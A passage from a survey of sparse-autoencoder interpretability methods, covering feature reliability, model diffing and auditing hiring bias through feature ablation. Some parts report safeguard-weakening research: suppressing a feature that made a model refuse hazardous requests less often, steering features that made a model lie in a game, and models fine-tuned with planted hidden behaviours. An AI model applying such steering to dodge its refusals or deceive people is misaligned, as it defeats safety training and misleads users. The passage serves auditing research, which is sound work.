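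Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, reduce both absorption and merging. They train nested sets of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the features outside it. A small set that includes "starts with S" but not "short" still needs the general feature to reconstruct activations on the word "short", so training is less likely to suppress that feature there. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind called this substantial progress, but doubted that researchers could fix all the faults of SAEs.

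### Do different training runs find the same features?

If features were simply the model's own concepts, every training run should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights.

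Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42 percent of features were shared, and in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

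Features unique to one run had lower detection scores on average, but some had very good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and has a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer, often non-English words. An agent studying the same model with the other SAE might therefore find no feature for these citations.

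The overlap was larger for SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty above than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. It also rose with longer training and fell as the number of features increased.

A later study suggests that the differences matter less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75 percent average isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent figure, because the model and SAE size differed and the matching used only decoder directions.

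The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, contributed little to the model's predictions. They are active less often than stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them for a fair comparison. Removing stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions far more. Unstable features also tend to concern spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

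As a group, unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise, but each SAE divides that region differently. An agent that finds an unstable feature has probably found something real about the model, but the concept's boundaries may be a product of the SAE.

Unstable features have a small effect on average, but this is less reassuring when the behaviour under investigation is rare, because a feature that matters in one text out of a million would barely affect the average prediction. An agent can check whether an important feature is stable by looking for a similar direction in an SAE trained with another seed.

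Several methods can also make features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Others have trained SAEs on text written by the target model or tied feature directions more closely to the data.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find a unique, complete set of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, but the results with different seeds support their conclusions.

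### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A feature can also have an accurate description without revealing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they used the trained models but replaced every token's input with fresh random noise.

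Researchers compared SAEs from trained and random networks by sampling 100 features per SAE, having Llama 3.1 70B describe them and measuring fuzzing scores. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks in a one-layer model.

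A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference between random and trained networks.

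A feature for the word "she" is weak evidence about how a model treats women, even if its description scores well, because a sparse autoencoder could also find one in a network with random weights. An agent needs evidence that the feature depends on what the model has learned, such as activity on many words that imply a woman, or an effect on the model's decisions.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

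Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful despite these faults by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, did better on new kinds of prompts than classifiers restricted to a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a classifier using only a few features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single SAE feature did as well even on the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted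 the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In a public reply, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that this doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect SAE might give no advantage, because a classifier based on a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues had noted that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses.

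Another of their results avoids this objection. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes all the features. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that helps to recognise harmful requests, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

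The SAE helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe.

After these and other negative results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had also found that SAE features didn't consistently improve on simple baselines for classifying text. Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

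### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these negative results all come from tasks where the concept is already known. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests or make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can train a probe or write a prompt for that concept. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because it supplies a long list of candidates.

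Their main example is a study, co-written by Movva, that looked for concepts that predict how many readers a news headline attracts. An SAE turned the headlines into features, a statistical method selected the ones that predicted engagement, and a language model described them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using topic models.

Unreliable features do less harm when they are used to suggest hypotheses, because researchers can check each hypothesis without the SAE. Suppose a feature leads researchers to hypothesise that headlines about protests attract readers, but absorption leaves the feature inactive on half of those headlines. A language model can label whether each headline is about a protest, and the researchers can test the hypothesis on those labels. The same fault directly worsens the result when the feature is used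 for detection or steering.

This argument is convincing for concepts that an SAE finds, but checking the list of candidates can't recover a concept missing from it. The argument also doesn't show that an SAE is the best source of candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods identified accidental patterns in datasets about as well as SAEs, so an agent that uses SAE features for discovery still needs to be compared with such methods.

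In the hiring example, the auditor already suspects gender, so changing the name on an application or training a probe is a more direct test than searching for a gender feature. An SAE could be more useful for finding what else affects the ranking, such as career breaks or membership of certain clubs. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to extend audits beyond the demographic details that researchers already test.

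### Why a missing feature proves little

An agent may search thousands of feature descriptions for a concept and find nothing, even though the model represents it. The concept may be in the reconstruction error, or have a feature only in a larger SAE or one trained with another seed. More specific features may have absorbed it, or a merged feature may include it but have a description that mentions something else. The concept may also be represented in a different layer, or its feature may have a poor description, as did the one in EleutherAI's biography classifier that promoted "her" and "she".

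In the harmful-request experiment, no single feature separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but a linear probe on the same activations separated them almost perfectly. An agent looking for one "harmful intent" feature could have concluded that the model had no information about harmful intent.

A failed search does count for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let $P$ be the probability, before the search, that the model represents the concept, and $q$ the probability that the search finds a matching feature if it does. If the search never produces a false match, then after finding nothing the probability is

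$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{P(1-q)}{P(1-q) + (1-P)}.$$

With the invented values $P = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, a failed search lowers the probability that the model represents the concept from 50 to 29 percent. For gender, which almost any language model must represent to use pronouns correctly, $P$ might be 0.99, and the same failed search would lower it only to about 98 percent. For nearly every concept, $q$ is unknown, and the share of features that reappear across seeds can't be used in its place because it is a share of features, not concepts.

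An agent can get better evidence by training a linear probe for the concept on the original activations. If the probe works on new kinds of text, the information is present, though the model may not use it. The agent can then train the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstruction. If this probe performs clearly worse, the SAE has lost some of the information. If it performs about as well, the information is somewhere in the features and the search missed it. If the probe on the original activations also fails, there is stronger evidence that the concept is absent, but only for that layer and for information that a linear classifier can detect.

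## How does an agent find the features that bear on a suspected behaviour?

SAGE and DAFI start from a feature that someone has already picked. An auditor who suspects that a model ranks women's job applications lower has no such feature yet, so an agent must shortlist candidates from an SAE with tens of thousands of features or more before it can test anything.

### Routes to a shortlist

An agent can find relevant features with the least effort by searching the feature descriptions for ones close in meaning to the question. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this works well, a search of a collection of texts for "model stuck in repetitive loop". An ordinary search by meaning returned a text about such loops, while a search through SAE features returned a text that repeated itself, because one feature's description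 was about repetitive output.

Searching by description misses features whose descriptions are absent or indirect. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers written in an imaginative tone with answers in other tones, the feature that differed most had a description about groups gathering to share stories. A search for "imaginative" could easily miss it. The SAE they used, for Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 features, but they found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, which released the SAE, had removed many harmful features. If so, the search is least reliable for harmful behaviour, which auditors often care about most.

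An agent can also run the model on relevant prompts and list the features that activate most strongly. This method doesn't depend on feature descriptions. On job applications, though, the top features will probably be for dates, job titles and the layout of a CV. A feature that responds weakly to the applicant's gender may be far down the list, even if it affects how the model ranks applicants.

Contrasting two sets of prompts removes most of this clutter. If the agent compares applications from women with the same applications under men's names, the CV features cancel out. But the contrast also picks up any accidental difference between the sets, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's harmful-request data, and it misses features that are equally active on both. The agent can find features that respond to gender by contrasting names, or features associated with the model's decisions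 by contrasting applications that the model ranked high with ones it ranked low.

Finally, an agent can compare two models, or one model at two stages of training. This helps when an auditor knows that something changed but not what. It misses whatever the two have in common, so comparing a model before and after fine-tuning won't reveal a bias it already had.

### How FeatureFinder contrasts sets of prompts

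The search component of InterpAgent, FeatureFinder, automates the contrast between sets of prompts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe these steps:

1. FeatureFinder runs the target model on $N$ prompts with group labels, such as their language. It fills a matrix in which $A_{i,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on prompt $i$, for example averaged over the last few tokens. It then rescales the values and takes logarithms, so that a few very strong activations don't dominate.
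2. It compresses each prompt's activations to at most 200 numbers, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting network into clusters.
3. For each feature, it ranks all the prompts by activation and tests whether those in one group rank higher than the rest (the Wilcoxon rank-sum test).
4. It corrects the p-values for the number of features tested.
5. It drops features with a small difference between the groups. Cohen's d, for instance, must exceed 0.3.
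6. A language model judges which of the remaining features are specific and relevant to the request.

In their main text, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare the labelled groups in step 3, but in their appendix they compare the clusters from step 2. Labels chosen in advance are the safer basis for the test. Clustering puts prompts with similar activations together, so a test on the same activations will find differences between clusters even in random data. The clusters also match the real groups only loosely. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, their agreement with the language labels was 0.315, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a smaller set of 17 languages, it was 0.024 with the same settings.

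### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, a common size, and none of them distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the agent accepts every feature with a p-value below 0.01, about 164 features will pass by chance (16,384 × 0.01). If instead 200 features do distinguish the sets and all of them pass, about 162 of the other 16,184 will also pass by chance, so about 45 percent of the accepted features will be false positives.

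FeatureFinder uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries in the list. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries the agent will accept. It then keeps the first $k$ features. In the example, with $q$ at 1 percent, it would keep about 202 features, of which about 2 would be false. A feature would need a p-value below about 0.00012 to get in. FeatureFinder is stricter still and sets $q$ at 0.1 percent.

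The correction protects only against differences that arise by chance. If all the French prompts were longer than the others, features that respond to length would also pass the test. With hundreds of prompts per group, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so FeatureFinder also filters by effect size. However, its threshold for Cohen's d is lenient. If the activations followed bell curves, a d of 0.3 would mean that a random prompt from the group has a higher activation than a random prompt from outside it only 58 percent of the time.

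### What FeatureFinder found

In the main test, FeatureFinder looked for features specific to five language families in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Language family | Passed the statistical filters | Kept by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 753 | 30 |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 |
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 |
| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 |

The language model rejected over 99 percent of the candidates, so the shortlist depends far more on its judgment than on the statistics. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not report checking how many of the rejected features were relevant.

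Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran FeatureFinder on Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content, in three layers. It kept five features for code, four for maths and four for harmful content. The code and maths features were mostly in the earliest of the three layers, and the harmful-content features were mostly in the later two. This fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts, but 13 features are too few to establish it. In every category, the chosen features were significantly more active on matching prompts than on random ones. Since FeatureFinder selects features for this difference, the result is informative only if the prompts weren't also used to select the features, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't say that they used new ones.

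A better check uses a small code model trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes its individual neurons easier to interpret. Other researchers had already found, by hand, four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. FeatureFinder, applied to neurons instead of SAE features, found two of them. One of the two it missed is active on both single and double quotes, and the model uses it for both, so comparing single-quote prompts with double-quote prompts could not reveal it.

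In a safety case study, FeatureFinder compared hazardous requests with similar harmless ones. InterpAgent favoured candidate features that stayed active when the prompts changed, since these were less likely to depend on particular words. It then suppressed the top candidate in the instruction-tuned version of the model, which made the model less likely to refuse a hazardous request. The model still answered a harmless question normally and refused an unrelated illicit request. This suggests that the feature contributes to some refusals, but the test used only a handful of prompts and included no comparison with random directions of the same size.

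### Features that change during training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used features to find out what a model had learned in training. The model, Qwen3-235B, received rewards for gaining territory in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Two training runs, one successful and one not, produced 6,400 game records (trajectories). The main analysis used 900 from the successful run. For comparison, language models worked in stages to summarise 1,800 trajectories from both runs, then proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

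Yan and colleagues gave the game records to a separate reader model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 262,000 features. They looked for features whose activity on the player's own text rose or fell as Qwen's training went on. Because these features come from Gemma rather than Qwen, they describe what is in the text and are not evidence about how Qwen computes its moves. A language model described the candidate features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest. One group, for example, covered the adoption of a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

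With so many features, some will correlate with training progress by chance, so the hypotheses need a separate test. Yan and colleagues gave language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if the judges answered significantly more accurately with it than without it. Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy also rated whether each hypothesis was helpful.

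| Source of hypotheses | Passed the automated test | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |

The 90 percent is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. For a hypothesis that some behaviour increases with training, the late excerpt came from a passage where the feature was active, and the early one was random. A judge who knows the hypothesis can identify the late excerpt by looking for the behaviour, even if the behaviour was equally common throughout training, as long as it was rare in random excerpts. When both excerpts were random, single features helped almost as much on average (7 points instead of 8), which is reassuring, but the published comparison doesn't include the grouped features.

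The hypotheses helped people much less consistently than they helped the judges. In a second study, 32 participants gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Knowing that the model increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 35. But a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language at all. Only one hypothesis from the language-model summaries helped. The individual figures are rough, with about 15 responses per hypothesis, but the experts' ratings clearly did not reliably predict which hypotheses would help people with this task. The short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage, since the summaries tend to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game.

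Yan and colleagues also added ten of the feature-based hypotheses to the prompt of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 for ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. However, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.05 for that many games, and give 0.006 only if there were twenty games in each condition. Any sensible advice about strategy might also have improved the untrained model's score, but the experiment didn't test this.

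The most useful discovery was probably that Qwen had learned to send duplicate messages, a side effect of giving it a small reward for each message. One feature revealed the duplicates, and while looking into them, the researchers noticed that Qwen also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search confirmed both behaviours, so these findings don't depend on the SAE being right.

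### Does an SAE add anything to reading the outputs?

A language model can also compare two sets of texts by reading them. Jiang and colleagues tested this against an SAE method that used Llama 3.3 70B to read the texts. For the SAE method, they counted how many texts in each set activated each feature, took the features with the largest differences between sets, and had a language model turn them into hypotheses. In the two baselines, a language model read the texts in pairs and noted differences, which it then summarised or clustered.

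A judge model checked how often each hypothesised behaviour occurred, and the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' did. One of the SAE's hypotheses was that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other models. The SAE used 3.5 million tokens to compare Grok-4 and two other models with the rest, while the baselines used 25 to 28 million, because the SAE can process each text once and reuse the result. In simpler comparisons, it used about half as many tokens as the baselines.

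Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, and a result from Jiang and colleagues fits this argument. In the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for maths and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the answers. The answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had not found this pattern. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and confirmed that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even when answering coding questions.

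Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They improved the clustering baseline, let the SAE's reader model see the prompts as well as the answers, and evaluated the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They also objected to judging hypotheses by differences in frequency alone. If a hypothesis applies to a share $f$ of the prompts and picks the right model with accuracy $a$ when it applies, this measure is

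$$f \times (2a - 1).$$

A behaviour that occurs on 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that occurs on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55 percent of the time, although an auditor would learn much more from the first.

The two methods performed about equally well overall when frequency and accuracy were measured separately. The SAE's hypotheses usually described more superficial properties of the text. When a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, the language model reported more tables, while the SAE reported more "|" and "-" characters. Each method also found differences the other missed. Only the language model reported that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave shorter answers (68 tokens on average instead of 496), and only the SAE explicitly identified the Gemini preview's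 greater use of mathematical notation.

The stronger baseline probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, though they also used different models, prompts and measures. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a similar case in text classification, where a better baseline reduced the apparent advantage of SAEs. It also warns against attributing every difference between studies to the baselines. Kempf and colleagues compared only the quality of the hypotheses, so the SAE's lower cost in large comparisons is still an advantage.

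Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B from an earlier study, fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this hidden assumption, and both reported only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. They missed the assumption because the prompts came from ordinary conversations with chatbots and rarely brought it out. A language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to reveal it, and even on those, the original and fine-tuned models both assumed a female user less than 7 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model did reveal the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. An auditor looking for bias in hiring would likewise need prompts about hiring, whichever method they used.

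### Comparing the models' activations

Behaviour that seldom appears in the outputs may still leave traces in the activations. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for what is unusual about a model's activations compared with those of four other models. They first train a single SAE on the four models together, which gives each token one shared list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{z}$. For a new target model, they fit only a matrix $\mathbf{D}$ that predicts its activations $\mathbf{h}$ from these strengths. The rest,

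$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z},$$

is what the shared features fail to explain. A second SAE, trained on $\mathbf{r}$, supplies candidates for features peculiar to the target.

To test this, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to promote one of three things: a fictional dessert brand, an obsolete theory of astronomy, or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were in conversations that showed the planted behaviour than in controls. A feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds for each model). When they used an ordinary SAE on Mistral instead, the best such feature ranked 12th, and with a crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models together) it ranked 9th. Suppressing the top six features removed the planted behaviour entirely, though it could also make the answers generic.

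This is good evidence that the method ranks the right feature higher when the auditor already has suitable prompts. It doesn't show that the method would find a hidden objective nobody suspected, because the ranking used conversations chosen to display the planted behaviour. An agent that examined the top 20 features from either older method would also have found the planted behaviour in Mistral. Wu and Che didn't run the older methods on Qwen.

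A feature of the remainder may not be peculiar to the target. The shared features leave 31 to 53 percent of the variance unexplained even in the models they were trained on, so a new model's remainder must include much that is ordinary. Conversely, if all four reference models also ranked women's applications lower, the shared features could account for the target's bias and make it look normal.

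## How can one test whether a suspected bias is reflected in features and driven by them?

Descriptions written from activating examples mostly name topics, so searching them finds features for text about a behaviour more readily than features involved in the behaviour itself. An auditor who searches for "discrimination" may find a feature that is active on news reports about lawsuits and on legal definitions. This is evidence that the target model recognises the topic, but the feature could stay at zero while the model rejects an applicant because of her name, since nothing in her application mentions discrimination.

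*The Secret Agenda* (2025) shows that features whose descriptions match a behaviour may have little effect on it. The researchers used keywords such as "deception" and "dishonesty" to choose features from an SAE for a Gemma model, then changed the strengths of features to see whether the model would lie more or less in a game. They found that this affected deception in only three cases. In the first, suppressing three features as far as possible occasionally prevented a lie but made the text much less coherent. In the second, strengthening "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie where it otherwise didn't. In the third, strengthening a feature described as "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which a keyword search for deception would not have found, produced guilty confessions in the style of a public apology.

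### Five claims, each with its own test

Claiming that a feature reflects a bias is different from claiming that it drives the bias, and both claims require that the bias exists. The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model's decisions are biased | Compare decisions on prompts that differ only in the applicant's group |
| A feature differs between the groups | Compare the feature's activation on the same matched prompts |
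| The difference is general | Repeat the comparison on new prompts, with other names and other jobs |
| The feature contributes to the bias | Ablate the feature and measure the bias again |
| The effect is specific to this feature | Ablate comparable features, and check that the model still works normally |

A bias is reflected in a feature if the model's decisions are biased and the feature's activation differs between the groups on new prompts too. An auditor also needs the two ablation results to say that the feature drives the bias.

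### Measuring the bias with matched applications

Suppose a firm's model accepts or rejects job applications. An auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. Let $y_k^{m}$ be 1 if the model accepts the man's version of application $k$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $y_k^{w}$ be the same for the woman's version. The bias is the difference between the acceptance rates:

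$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(y_k^{m} - y_k^{w}\right)$$

In this invented example, the model accepts 400 of the men's versions and 340 of the women's, so $B$ is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. It accepts only the man's version in 90 pairs, only the woman's in 30, and treats both versions the same in the other 880. The 95 percent confidence interval for the bias is about 4 to 8 points. With 100 applications and the same proportions, the interval would be about −1 to 13 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out zero bias.

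The two versions differ only in the name, so the name must cause the gap. But a first name also suggests a person's age, class and ethnicity, so the auditor needs many names for each group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, made 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with 15 names typical of Black Americans and 15 typical of White Americans. They also compared names within each group to check whether any change of name would produce the same internal differences.

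Changing a less obvious clue than a name, such as a hobby, may not signal the group at all. To check this, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) has language models guess an applicant's gender and ethnicity from the CV alone, then removes one kind of clue at a time. Ethnicity became harder to guess without the applicant's languages, and gender without hobbies and activities.

If the test finds no bias, the prompts may have been too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, the four open models showed a racial gap of at most about 2 points. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and culture description from its careers page, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points appeared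 across the models tested. The models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, so an auditor looking only for a bias against women would have missed it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant difference by race or gender in its own hiring task. A finding of bias, or of no bias, therefore applies only to the model and the kind of prompt tested.

The model's stated reasons can't replace the comparison, because they can omit the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

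### Encoding the name without using it

The auditor can now list the features whose activation differs between the two versions, correcting for the number of features tested, as in FeatureFinder. Repeating the comparison with new names removes features that respond only to "Danielle". The remaining features respond to women's names in general, but they affect the decision only if later layers use their directions to compute the choice between "accept" and "reject".

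Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma 3 12B encoded race in this way but approved mortgages at the same rate for both groups of names. The average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer, from a length of almost 0 to about 1,200. When they steered the model by adding this average difference to the activations in its middle layers, nearly all decisions reversed in some conditions. They conclude that the hidden information is relevant to decisions and that testing outputs alone isn't enough.

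However, even their weakest steering added five times the average difference, and the strongest added 40 times. The reversals therefore show how the model reacts to an exaggerated signal. At its natural size, the signal had no detectable effect on approvals, so the experiment doesn't establish that race drives ordinary decisions. It still identifies a weakness that someone could exploit. Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model discriminate by rewording its prompts and by light fine-tuning. They could not trace the racial difference to particular SAE features.

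To separate features that the decision uses from features that only encode the group, one needs an estimate of each feature's effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define this effect with a pair of prompts. In the hiring example, let $s$ be the logit for "accept" minus the logit for "reject" on the woman's version. The effect of feature $i$ is the change in $s$ when the auditor replaces the feature's strength there, $f_i^{w}$, with its strength on the man's version, $f_i^{m}$. Doing this separately for tens of thousands of features would take too long, so they estimate it from the slope of $s$:

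$$\text{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{m} - f_i^{w}\right)$$

If a feature has strength 3 on the woman's version and 0 on the man's, and the slope is −0.2, changing the 3 to 0 should raise $s$ by about 0.6. A feature with the same strengths but a slope of zero encodes the difference between the names just as well but has no estimated effect. Running the model on the two prompts and computing the slopes once gives estimates for all the features. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where averaging the slope over ten intermediate values improved them.

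Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used estimates of this kind to compare the two sorts of feature in Gemma 2 9B. They chose one set of features whose activity correlated with a demographic group and another with the largest estimated effects on the model's answer. They ablated each set and tested the model on matching names to a race or gender, which requires recognising groups, and on matching professions to a race or gender, which brings out stereotypes. Ablating the features with large estimated effects reduced the racial and gender stereotypes about professions and left name recognition intact. This suggests that, in these tasks, the model's stereotypes depended at least partly on different features from its ability to recognise a group.

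Choosing features by their estimated effects failed on another task, in which the model had to state the level of education a profession requires. Ablating the features with large estimated effects increased the bias, while ablating the correlated features reduced it. An auditor can use either method to choose candidate features, but must ablate them and measure the bias to find out how they affect it.

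### Ablation, with something to compare it to

To ablate a set $S$ of features, the auditor subtracts their contributions from the activations of every token and lets the model continue:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

This leaves all the other features and the reconstruction error in place. If $B_S$ is the bias that the auditor measures after the ablation, the share of the bias removed is

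$$R = 1 - \frac{B_S}{B}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the bias disappears, 0 if it stays the same, negative if it grows and above 1 if it reverses. $R$ means little when $B$ is close to zero, which is another reason to establish the bias in the outputs first.

Suppose the auditor has found eight features that respond to women's names and have large estimated effects. The invented results below come from 1,000 pairs of applications that the auditor did not use to choose the features.

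| Features ablated | Men's versions accepted | Women's versions accepted | Bias | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 34.0% | 6.0 points | – |
| The eight candidates | 37.5% | 36.0% | 1.5 points | 75% |
| Eight comparable features (average of 100 sets) | 39.6% | 33.9% | 5.7 points | 5% |
| The 500 most active features | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 points | 100% |

Ablating the 500 most active features removes the whole bias, but only because the model then rejects almost everyone. Ablation can make a model treat all applicants equally by destroying its ability to evaluate applications, so the auditor has to check that the ablated model still accepts about as many people as before, still favours well-qualified applicants, and still does well on unrelated tasks.

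The comparison sets show how much the gap shrinks by chance, as random directions do in a steering experiment. Their features should be active about as often and as strongly as the candidates. Otherwise, they will disturb the model less and make the candidates look special. If none of 100 such sets removes as much as 75 percent of the bias, a result like the candidates' would occur by chance at most about once in a hundred tries.

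Even so, 75 percent is a rough estimate. If 95 of the pairs still get different decisions after the ablation, the remaining bias of 1.5 points has a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3.4 points, so the eight features could account for anywhere from less than half of the bias to all of it.

A large $R$ also doesn't mean that the features respond only to gender. Setting a feature to zero removes its whole contribution, including any part unrelated to the name. A more exact test gives each feature its strength from the other version of the application, so that it changes only by the amount it differs between the two. This works best if both names have the same number of tokens, so that the two texts line up.

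Candidate features may still be involved in the bias even if ablating them changes nothing. Other features may carry the same information, as happens when an SAE splits one concept across several features, or earlier layers may already have used that information.

### A feature that tracked failures without causing them

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, put a promising feature through several of these checks, and the feature failed. They studied task failure rather than social bias, but the problem has the same form, because changing one word in a prompt changes the model's success rate. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct completion is "Mary". The model completed 79.7 percent of them correctly.

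They then compared the activations of 24,576 features on failed and successful prompts. One feature, which Neuronpedia describes as a feature for cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on the failures (Cohen's d = 2.93). It was active on the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys" and almost nowhere else. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences and on 19 of the other 255. The obvious explanation was that the model represented door keys as encryption keys and failed to track the names.

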